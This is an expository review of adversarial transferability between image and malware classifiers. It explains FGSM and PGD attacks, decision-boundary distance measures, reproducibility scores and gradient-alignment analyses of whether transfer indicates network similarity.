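# Adversarial transferability as a measure of similarity between neural networks

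## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and transfer

An input altered to fool one neural network often fools others too, a tendency called adversarial transferability. Most of the evidence comes from image classification. A researcher changes the pixel values of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts that a person would barely notice, and the network mislabels it. A second network, trained separately and perhaps built quite differently, often mislabels the altered photograph too. This matters for security because attackers can prepare an attack on their own network and then use it on one they cannot inspect. Some researchers have also treated transferability as a measure of similarity, because two networks fooled by the same altered inputs presumably divide up the space of possible inputs in much the same way.

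A classifier is a function that takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and returning the class with the highest score. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The network's answer changes at this boundary only if no third class scores higher. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so the boundary is a surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and nobody can map all of it. Transfer is appealing in large part because it probes two such surfaces without mapping them. It only requires making some altered images and running them through both networks.

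Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, L(x, y), which is high when the network gives the true label y of an input x a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. An attacker changes the input instead of the weights. The input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel's value rises. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

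### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input x′ that the network misclassifies although it lies within a set distance ε, the perturbation budget, of a correctly classified input x. Without this limit, the change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and labelling it "dog" would not be a mistake. The budget usually applies to each pixel, so ε = 4/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Some authors limit the overall length of the change instead, and results under the two kinds of limit are not directly comparable.

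The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Their explanation of why such a crude step works starts with a purely linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average size of m, a step that matches the sign of every weight moves the score by ε·m·n. With the 150,528 numbers of the image above, a budget of 4/255 and an invented weight size of 0.01, the score moves by about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06.

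Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a smaller size α, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the iterative method, I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clipping pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range. Projected gradient descent, PGD, has almost the same form:

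x₀ = a random point within the budget,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here Π returns the nearest point that the budget allows. For a per-pixel budget, this is the same clipping that I-FGSM uses, so in practice PGD differs only in its random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences.

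All three formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label y* in advance and takes steps that reduce L(x, y*), so the plus sign before the step becomes a minus.

### Counting transfer

The attacker makes the adversarial example on the source network, which many papers call the "surrogate", and then tries it without further adjustment on the target network. Confusingly, a "targeted attack" is one that aims for a particular label, and the term is unrelated to the target network.

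Suppose that two networks classify the same 1,000 images correctly, and that someone attacks one of the networks, the source, on every image. The counts below are invented.

| | Target now wrong | Target still right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fooled | 360 | 440 | 800 |
| Source not fooled | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The own-attack rate, which papers call the white-box success rate, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The transfer rate, which is the share of all these examples that the target misclassifies, is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%.

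Other papers measure transfer differently, so their methods would give different numbers for the same table. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only the examples that fooled the source, which gives 360 out of 800, or 45%. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the target's remaining accuracy, here 60%, so a low figure means strong transfer. The formula in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides by the total number of adversarial examples made. If the test set includes images that the target already got wrong, those ordinary mistakes can count as transfer.

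A high success rate on the source network does not guarantee a high transfer rate. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the source and a perturbation budget of 16/255, one-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 in 49.2% of cases and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, in 54.6%. The iterative version, I-FGSM, fooled ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases but VGG-16 in only 36.5% and ViT, a transformer, in 7.5%. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, and VMI-FGSM, which also adds variance tuning, recover much of the transferability that I-FGSM loses.

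The choice of attack budget can reverse which of two families of networks appears to have more similar members. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) attacked networks that estimate the direction of motion in a film. One family copies the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, and the other consists of ordinary convolutional networks. When each attack was just large enough to fool its source network, 15% of attacks transferred within the fly family and 29% between convolutional networks of the same size. When all attacks had the same fixed budget, the figures were 61% and 50%.

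### How transfer was found and first interpreted

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half, and network C, which was the same size as A, on the other. Examples made on A fooled B in 26.2% of cases and C in 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, barely above the networks' error rate of about 2% on unmodified digits. When the researchers increased the standard deviation of the changes made on A from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% for B and 43% for C, while the error rates with random noise stayed below 3%.

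They concluded that adversarial examples are not simply a product of one network's overfitting. In the same experiment, examples made on B fooled A in only 6.25% of cases, while examples made on A fooled B in 26.2%. This asymmetry makes it harder to treat transfer as a measure of similarity, which should be the same in both directions. That is one reason why the SAT score, a later attempt to quantify transfer, uses both directions.

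Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as improbable "pockets", scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this picture because it did not explain why different networks would share the pockets. They argued that if networks respond almost linearly, any large enough step partly along the gradient produces an adversarial example. Adversarial examples would then fill broad regions, and the regions of two networks could easily overlap. They also proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier, and therefore each other. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear network and a much less linear one. In cases where both networks being compared erred, the linear network chose the same wrong digit as the deep one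 84.6% of the time, and the less linear network did so 54.3% of the time.

The evidence supports the geometric part of this account better than the linear part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports substantial non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation, and more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. But the broad regions do seem to exist. Paiton and colleagues searched around 100 images for many mutually perpendicular directions in which a boundary was close, and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, a pattern that isolated pockets would not produce.

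Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied transfer beyond neural networks. They made adversarial digits on a logistic regression, which is a linear model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them, even though a tree sorts images by a series of yes-or-no thresholds and has no input gradient. The perturbation budget was large, a quarter of the full range of pixel values. Their main interest was in practical attacks. Using a substitute model trained on the answers to 800 queries, they made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. The decision tree result is more informative about similarity, because whatever a tree and a logistic regression have in common is unlikely to be their inner workings.

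Liu and colleagues tested five large networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rather than on digits. They used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. Between pairs of different networks, 61% to 95% of untargeted examples transferred. Targeted examples always made the source network output the chosen label, but made another network output it in only 0% to 4% of cases. Targeted examples built against four networks at once made the fifth output the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, but they changed the images somewhat more.

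So adversarial examples were far more likely to make another network err than to make it give the same wrong label. A plot from the same study suggests why. Liu and colleagues drew a two-dimensional slice through the input space around one photograph, and the edges of the correctly labelled region lined up well across the five networks, but the labels farther out differed from network to network. Examples made on networks from the same family did not transfer better to ResNet-50. Those made on the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 fooled it in 79% and 82% of cases, compared with 83% for those made on VGG-16.

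### From transfer to similarity

Written out, the reasoning that leads from transfer to similarity runs as follows:

1. The altered input has crossed the source's decision boundary.
2. The same input has also crossed the target's decision boundary.
3. So the two boundaries lie close together in that place.
4. So the two networks are similar.

Counting how often the examples fool each network is enough to establish the two crossings, provided that random noise of the same size fools them much less often. The own-attack rate measures how often the examples cross the source's boundary, and the transfer rate measures how often they cross the target's. However, the transfer rate also includes the 40 examples in the invented table that fooled the target but not the source, and so never crossed the source's boundary.

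A successful transfer shows only that both networks' decision boundaries lie within the attack's budget along the direction of the attack, so the gap between them is smaller than the budget. Suppose that, as an image is moved in one direction, the source's answer changes at 2/255 and the target's at 7/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 crosses both boundaries and counts as a transfer, as it would if the boundaries were at 3/255 and 3.1/255. A small budget therefore supports a stronger conclusion about closeness than a large one. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap itself by recording how far an input could move before each model's answer changed. Comparing the two networks' input gradients is a related test of whether the quickest way to cross the boundary is the same for both.

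Untargeted transfer also does not show which boundary the example crossed. The source network may classify an image of a cat as a dog while the target classifies it as a lorry. Targeted attacks, or a count of how often the two networks agree on the wrong label, can test for the stronger match in which both make the same mistake.

Two networks' decision boundaries may also be close only near the input. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a student network trained to imitate other networks matched their boundaries near the input but missed the wide regions farther out. One-step attacks made on the student transferred well, but PGD attacks transferred less well.

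Whether close decision boundaries indicate similar networks depends on what "similar" means. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer is directly related to the similarity of the two models. An experiment with small neural networks, which measured similarity as the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, suggests the same relationship. Testing whether networks have similar internal activations or ancestry takes evidence from outside the attack, such as pairs of networks with a known common origin or other similarity measures applied to the same pairs. It also requires ruling out other explanations for shared weaknesses, such as training on the same data or adversarial training of both networks, which can make attacks transfer even across different architectures.

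Inferring from low transfer that two models are dissimilar is even riskier. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so two models can learn the same task and both be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors of faked images depended more on a shared backbone (the main body of the network) under one attack and more on shared pretraining and training data under another. A low transfer rate between two detectors may therefore reflect the choice of attack.

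## Measuring the gap between two decision boundaries

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between two models' decision boundaries by moving test inputs along straight lines and comparing how far each input had to move before each model changed its answer. Transfer alone cannot give the size of this gap.

### Distances along a line

Let d be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The minimum distance from an input x to the boundary of a model f in that direction is

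MinDist(f) = the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + t·d) ≠ f(x)

and the inter-boundary distance between two models f₁ and f₂ is

InterDist(f₁, f₂) = |MinDist(f₁) − MinDist(f₂)|

If one model changes its answer after 1.6 units and the other after 2.0, the inter-boundary distance is 0.4. These are straight-line distances (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), not limits on how much each pixel can change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so a change of length 5 spread evenly across the image would alter each pixel by about 0.18.

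Tramèr and colleagues used three directions for each input x. The "legitimate" direction leads to the nearest test input with a different label. The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example made on the first model, usually with a single gradient step. The random direction leads to a point drawn at random from all those in the input space that the first model labels differently from x. Because the first model supplies the adversarial direction, swapping the two models can change the measured gap, just as it can change a transfer rate.

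They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between classes) and a fully connected neural network on MNIST, and again on DREBIN. DREBIN is a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless, which they reduced to 1,000 yes-or-no features. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first model's boundary. With logistic regression on MNIST, for example, the boundary was about 4 units away in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. The boundaries were closest together in the adversarial direction and farthest apart in the random one, which fits the old observation that noise rarely fools a network.

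The support vector machine was the exception, with much larger gaps to the other models in its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was because their implementation trained a separate classifier for each digit against all the others, which posed a different problem to the attacker. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the way ten classifiers are combined can make two models look far apart even when they have learned much the same task.

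The researchers were surprised that the boundaries were close even in directions unrelated to an attack, but geometry may explain some of this. Suppose two boundaries are flat and parallel near an input, 1.6 and 2.0 units away by the shortest route. A slanted line might reach them at 3.2 and 4.0 units, but the gap would still be a quarter of the distance to the nearer boundary. To the extent that real boundaries are like this, closeness in one direction implies closeness in the others, so measurements in three directions are not three independent confirmations.

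The method also misses a good deal even along the lines it follows. It records the first change of answer regardless of the new label, so, like untargeted transfer, it cannot show whether two models make the same mistake. It moves in steps of 0.05, so it can miss a region of another class that is thinner than that. The published figures are averages over the test set, which can hide a large gap between the boundaries around a particular image. If nineteen images out of twenty had a gap of 0.13 and one had a gap of 4, the average would be only about 0.32.

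### Overshooting the boundary

Transfer depends on how the gap compares with the length of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurement with an ordinary neural network as the source and an adversarially trained network as the target. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. In the adversarial direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 units from the image on average. The gap to the target's boundary was 0.63, about twice the 0.32 measured with an ordinary target.

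Even if the target's boundary is always the farther of the two, an attack needs an average length of only 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 to cross both. The attack had a length of 5, so it went 3.36 units past the source's boundary, far enough to cross the target's as well.

The same numbers show that a successful transfer bounds the gap only loosely. When an attack of length 5 crosses a source boundary at 1.64 and also fools the target, the target's boundary could be anywhere up to 5, so the gap could be as large as 3.36. The measured gaps were about a tenth and a fifth of that. Adversarial training doubled the gap, but an attack of length 5 is long enough to transfer in both cases. Going by these averages, only an attack with a length between 1.96 and 2.27 would tell the two targets apart, because it would reach the ordinary target's boundary but not the adversarially trained target's.

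Another result from the same study fits this account. Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack that searches only the small region around an image where the source network is exactly linear, so it may find smaller changes. The attack fooled the source on 93% of the test images, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. A change that barely crosses the source's boundary can fall short of another network's boundary if that boundary is slightly farther away. However, the two attacks also change images in different directions, so overshoot may not be the only reason for the difference in transfer.

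The finding about adversarial training has dated more than the argument built on it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such defences leave the boundary roughly in place and only spoil the gradients an attacker relies on. Adversarial training on large datasets then used examples made in a single fast step, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Later methods move the boundary much more. When Paiton and colleagues moved photographs a distance of 0.5 toward the nearest boundary they could find, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified all of them, while an adversarially trained one still classified 65.4% correctly.

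### Counting the directions that fool a network

Measuring along a single line doesn't show how many other directions cross the boundary. To count them, Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes to the input as possible that each fool the source network on their own. They called the method Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS).

To a first approximation, a change r raises the loss by r · ∇ₓL, which is the length of r times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that the loss has to rise by γ before the network makes a mistake, and that the change may have a length of at most ε. Then the cosine must be at least

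α = γ / (ε·‖∇ₓL‖)

(The fraction appears upside down in the paper, which would put α above 1.) A short lemma shows that the number of mutually perpendicular directions that can all be this close to the gradient is at most 1/α², rounded down, and never more than the number of dimensions.

The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. The squares of the cosines between a gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each of k directions has a cosine of at least α, then k·α² ≤ 1. Rotating k perpendicular axes until the gradient makes the same angle with each gives every axis a cosine of 1/√k, which reaches the limit.

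For α = 0.15, 1/α² is 44.4, so there can be 44 such directions. In the construction that reaches this limit, each direction is about 81 degrees from the gradient, and a step along it raises the loss only about 15% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Doubling the budget ε halves α and allows four times as many directions. In practice γ is unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the largest number of successful changes.

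They ran the method on two pairs of MNIST networks, with changes of length at most 5. The last two columns show how often a random mixture of the directions fooled each network.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the source | Of these, also fool the target | Mixtures that fool the source | Mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 (56%) | 99% | 89% |
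| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 (15%) | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages per image, and for the most vulnerable images the fully connected source had more than 200 directions. Tramèr and colleagues took the 24.87 shared directions as evidence that two networks share a large part of their adversarial space, and that their boundaries must therefore be very close. The convolutional pair supports this much less strongly. A single gradient step transferred in 68% of cases, but only about one in seven of the perpendicular directions did. Gradient steps can therefore transfer fairly often between two networks that share only a small fraction of their other adversarial directions.

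For DREBIN they used another method, because its features are either present or absent. They divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. On average 42 groups fooled the source, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Flipping ten features at random had no such effect. They did not check whether the altered apps would still work as malware.

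The counts for MNIST have a flaw that Paiton and colleagues found in 2026. Before passing an altered image to the network, Tramèr and colleagues clipped its pixels to the valid range, which can alter the direction of a change. For two black pixels, both with value 0, the changes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are perpendicular. But a pixel cannot go below 0, so clipping turns the second change into (0.5, 0), which is only 45 degrees from the first. Clipping has a large effect on MNIST because most of each image is black. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 images, they found no pair of changes that was still perpendicular after clipping.

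Many different changes fooled the source network, and a good share of them transferred. But the claim that the networks share a space of about 25 dimensions is no longer well supported, because changes at smaller angles to each other partly overlap.

Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by enforcing both requirements, valid pixels and perpendicular directions, during their search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they stopped after finding 50 directions for each image. A change of length 0.25 in the closest direction reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 95% to 2%, and the same change in the tenth-closest direction reduced it to 10%. The search was harder on MNIST, where it found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

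Paiton and colleagues did not test their directions on a second network, so their search gives no new figure for how many directions two networks share. They trained MNIST networks from five random starting points and found that, for a given image, the distances to the boundary varied less between networks than between images. The networks' boundaries are therefore at similar distances from an image, but they may not be in the same place. The fifty directions also don't establish where the boundary is in the directions between them. When they sampled those directions, the boundary was usually close there too, but sometimes it was much farther away.

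### Comparing predictions on a plane

Two networks with the same accuracy can have different decision boundaries. They give different labels to inputs in the region between those boundaries, a disagreement that *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) calls churn. One can estimate the size of this region by labeling many points with both networks, without searching for either boundary.

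The difficulty is choosing the points. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, showed that points chosen at random from the whole input space are almost useless. They proved that a network whose output varies smoothly enough gives nearly the same output on almost all images made of random pixels, and that this effect strengthens as the number of pixels grows. In their experiments, one network labelled all such images "bird", and another labelled them "frog" or "automobile". If a network gives nearly all noise the same label, the distance along the random direction used by Tramèr and colleagues mostly reflects how far an image is from one very large region.

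Somepalli and colleagues therefore stayed close to real images. They picked three training images from CIFAR-10 at random, which together define a flat plane through the input space, and asked both networks to label 2,500 points on the part of the plane around the three images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that get the same label from both networks, averaged over 500 such planes:

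R = average of (points with the same label from both networks) / (all points on the plane)

Comparing two networks takes 1.25 million predictions from each, but no gradients or attacks. The table gives the scores for networks of the same design trained more than once with a standard optimiser, and their accuracy on test images.

| Network | Reproducibility | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.74% | 95.30% |
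| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.92% | 93.13% |
| ViT (transformer) | 75.13% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer (neither convolution nor attention) | 66.51% | 82.04% |

Two runs of ResNet-18 that are each right on 95.3% of the test images must agree on at least 90.6% of them. On the planes they agreed on only 83.7% of the points, so the score captures differences that a comparison on test images would miss. The score also does not simply track accuracy, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT but less reproducible. Retraining the same design changes the label of roughly one point in six, and for some designs one in three, which is a useful reference point when using transfer to measure similarity.

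The score also depended on the optimiser, and rose to 87.22% for ResNet-18 with SAM, which searches for weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss. Wider convolutional networks were generally more reproducible than narrower ones, but Somepalli and colleagues found an exception when they trained ResNet-18s of many widths on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. Very narrow and very wide versions were reproducible, but the score dropped sharply around the width at which a network is just large enough to fit its training data. Around that width, the plane broke up into many small regions that differed between training runs.

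The convolutional networks had similar decision regions, whereas ViT, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from them and from each other. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test images but have dramatically different boundaries. Their own accuracy figures make this hard to accept as it stands. ResNet-18 is right on 95.3% of the test images and ViT on 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of them. Some of the difference on the planes probably arose because ViT had learned the task less well. The similarity among the convolutional networks is easier to interpret, because the accuracies of ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are only about two percentage points apart.

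A plane covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the shortest path across the boundary, which an attack looks for, almost always leads out of the plane. Two networks could therefore classify nearly every point between three photographs the same way and still have quite different weaknesses a short distance off the plane. Distances along adversarial directions have the opposite limitation, since they give a lot of information about the immediate surroundings of an image but little about the large regions between images. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds the practical objections that the search for distances is unstable and takes a lot of computation, and that plane scores vary a lot with the sample.

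A newer approach doesn't require choosing a line or a plane. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes sampling points in a small ball around each training example and estimating how much of the ball lies within a set distance of the boundary. A variant finds a boundary point between two training examples of opposite classes, by repeatedly halving the line between them, and samples around that point. The sampling covers all the input's dimensions, but the result measures how much boundary one network has in an area. Two networks could have the same volume with their boundaries in entirely different places, so comparing them would still require running the same points through both.

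## How gradients carry an attack from one network to another

An attack is computed using only the source network, to raise the source's loss. It also raises the target's loss if the target's input gradient points in a similar direction. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) expresses this as a formula with two factors. One depends only on the target, and the other on how closely the two networks' gradients align. A transfer rate reflects both factors, although only the alignment concerns how similar the networks are.

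### The rise in the target's loss

Let ĝ be the source's input gradient at an image x, and g the target's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ · g. This first-order approximation treats the loss as a flat slope and ignores its curvature. If the budget limits the overall length of the change to ε, the best single step on the source spends all of it along the source's gradient:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

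Substituting this step into δ · g gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the source's gradient has dropped out, so only its direction matters. An attacker with access to the target would step along g itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains when the attack comes from another network. With a cosine of 0.3, the transferred attack raises the target's loss 30% as much as a direct attack of the same length. With a negative cosine, it lowers the loss.

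Demontis and colleagues call ‖g‖ the size of the input gradient, S, and cos θ the gradient alignment, R. They add a third quantity, the variability of the loss landscape:

V = E[L²] − (E[L])²

V is the variance of the source's loss at a given input when the source is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data. It does not appear in the formula, which describes one straight step. A real attack takes many steps and may end at a local peak of the source's loss. If retraining would move that peak, the target probably has no peak in the same place.

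### Tests on digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested these quantities on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They used three linear classifiers (a support vector machine, logistic regression and a ridge classifier), a support vector machine with a curved boundary, a small neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each. Regularisation keeps a model simpler by penalising large weights or, in the random forest, limiting the depth of the trees. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

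The same tests on DREBIN let the attacker add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the app would keep working. An attack succeeded if the app passed a detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless apps.

Random forests have no gradients, so the test of alignment was limited to ten sources and 100 pairs of models. For each pair, the researchers compared the alignment with two other measurements. One was the correlation between the changes an attack made to the same inputs when run on the source and when run on the target. The other was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack.

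| Data | Correlation of alignment with similarity of the changes | Correlation of alignment with the ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (8 and 9) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks because six of the ten models are linear. The best attack on a linear model is a step along its gradient, so for those models the two measurements are nearly the same. The ratio of error rates is a better test because it measures actual mistakes. On DREBIN, alignment has a correlation of 0.69 with that ratio, which means it accounts for a little under half of the variation.

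Within each type of model, versions with larger gradients were easier to fool, as expected. A direct attack of length 1 fooled the weakly regularised linear support vector machine, which had the larger gradients, on 96% of the digits and the strongly regularised one on 19%. The pattern did not hold across types, since the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool.

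Doubling every score of a linear classifier doubles its gradient but leaves its decision boundary unchanged. Whether a perturbation causes a mistake depends on the input's distance to that boundary, and gradient size is only a proxy for this distance.

### A fragile target looks like a similar one

Suppose that the target's boundary is roughly flat near an image and lies at a distance m. A step of length ε along the source's gradient moves the image ε · cos θ toward that boundary, so the target makes a mistake when

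ε · cos θ > m

Suppose an attack of length 3 is applied to two hypothetical targets, A and B. A's boundary is only 0.5 from the image, and its gradient has a cosine of just 0.2 with the source's, so the attack moves the image 0.6 toward the boundary and crosses it. B's boundary is 2 away and the cosine is 0.8, so the attack moves the image 2.4 toward that boundary and crosses it too. Both count as successful transfers, even though B's gradient is much more similar to the source's than A's is.

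Changing the length of the transferred attack does not distinguish the two targets, because it starts to fool both at a length of 2.5 (0.5/0.2 for A and 2/0.8 for B). To tell them apart, one has to attack each target directly, which takes a length of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. Dividing these lengths by 2.5 recovers the cosines, 0.2 and 0.8. Normalised transfer rates use the same idea, dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target, but they fail when the allowed length is large enough for the direct attack to fool every target.

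The random forests are an example of this confusion. Attacks of length 1 from the ten sources gave the forests error rates of 43% to 54% on the digits, about as bad as guessing between two classes, but gave the other targets error rates of 2% to 28%. Judged by transfer alone, every source would seem more similar to a random forest than to another model of its own type.

When Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees, they found one that told 8 from 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack with a limit on the overall length of the change alters almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree. On DREBIN, where the attacker changed only a few features, the forests were among the hardest targets. Even when the attacker added 30 features, the forests missed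 only 2% to 15% of the malicious apps, compared with about 5% of the unaltered ones. Judged by transferability, the forests looked similar to the other models on the digits but not on DREBIN, largely because the attacker was working under a different kind of limit.

### Why transfer is unequal in the two directions

Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than in the other, because the distance to the boundary depends on the target, even though the cosine between the two gradients is the same whichever network is the source. The two linear support vector machines show this clearly because the first-order formula is exact for linear models, apart from the limits on pixel values. In the table, the average distance moved is the attack's length of 2 multiplied by the average cosine.

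| Source | Target | Average cosine | Distance moved toward the target's boundary | Target's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly regularised | Weakly regularised | 0.32 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised | 0.35 | 0.70 | 11% |

(The cosines differ slightly because the sources and targets learned from different images.) The direct attacks explain the gap. A direct attack of length 1 fooled the weakly regularised machine on 96% of the digits, so most digits were less than 1 from its boundary. The same attack fooled the strongly regularised machine on only 19%, so a movement of 0.70 usually fell short of that machine's boundary. Differences of this kind may also explain the asymmetry that Szegedy and colleagues found between their networks A and B.

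Limits on each pixel, the usual kind for images, add another source of asymmetry. The best step on the source is then ε · sign(ĝ), and the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives is

Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

The effect of a transferred attack, relative to a direct one, depends on the signs of the source's gradient but on the sizes of the target's, so it can change when the source and target are swapped. For example, if an image has two pixels and the gradients are (3, 1) for network A and (1, −2) for network B, an attack made on B has half the effect on A of a direct attack, since (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. An attack made on A lowers B's loss, since (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

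### Why simpler sources often transfer better

The choice of source also affects how well attacks transfer on average. With attacks of length 2 on the digits, the strongly regularised version of every model was the better source, as measured by the error rate averaged over all twelve targets.

| Type of source | Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
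| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| Curved support vector machine | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

Part of the explanation is that a weakly regularised model fits the peculiarities of its training sample, and its gradient reflects them. When two linear support vector machines were trained on separate sets of digits, their gradients had an average cosine of 0.14 with weak regularisation and 0.88 with strong regularisation. For the neural networks, the figures were 0.65 and 0.80. A stable source gradient is more likely to point toward what the target has also learned. The source needs little data to achieve this, and the strongly regularised linear machine still reached 64% when trained on a fifth of the images.

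Local peaks in the loss are also part of the explanation, but only for nonlinear models, because a linear model's score has no such peaks. An attack on a complex network can stop at a nearby peak that no other network shares. Adding momentum to the attack is one way to avoid this. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well from source models with a more variable loss, which fits both explanations.

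This is a problem for using transfer as a similarity score. Attacks of length 2 made on the strongly regularised linear machine gave the weakly regularised neural network an error rate of 68%, while attacks made on a second neural network with the same design and weak regularisation gave it 60%. Ranking sources by transfer would therefore place the linear model closer to the first network than the second network is. The cosines, 0.67 and 0.65, would give the same ranking by a small margin.

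Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, concluded that attacks made on more complex models are more likely to transfer, which is nearly the opposite of what Demontis and colleagues found. The two results may not conflict, because Demontis and colleagues compared versions of the same type of model and warned against comparing complexity across types. In their own figures, even the weakly regularised neural network was a better source of attacks than the strongly regularised logistic regression.

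### What similar gradients guarantee

The first-order formula describes one image and one small step. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses, bounds the probability of transfer while accounting for curvature. It defines an attack as transferring if both networks classify the original image correctly and the altered version wrongly.

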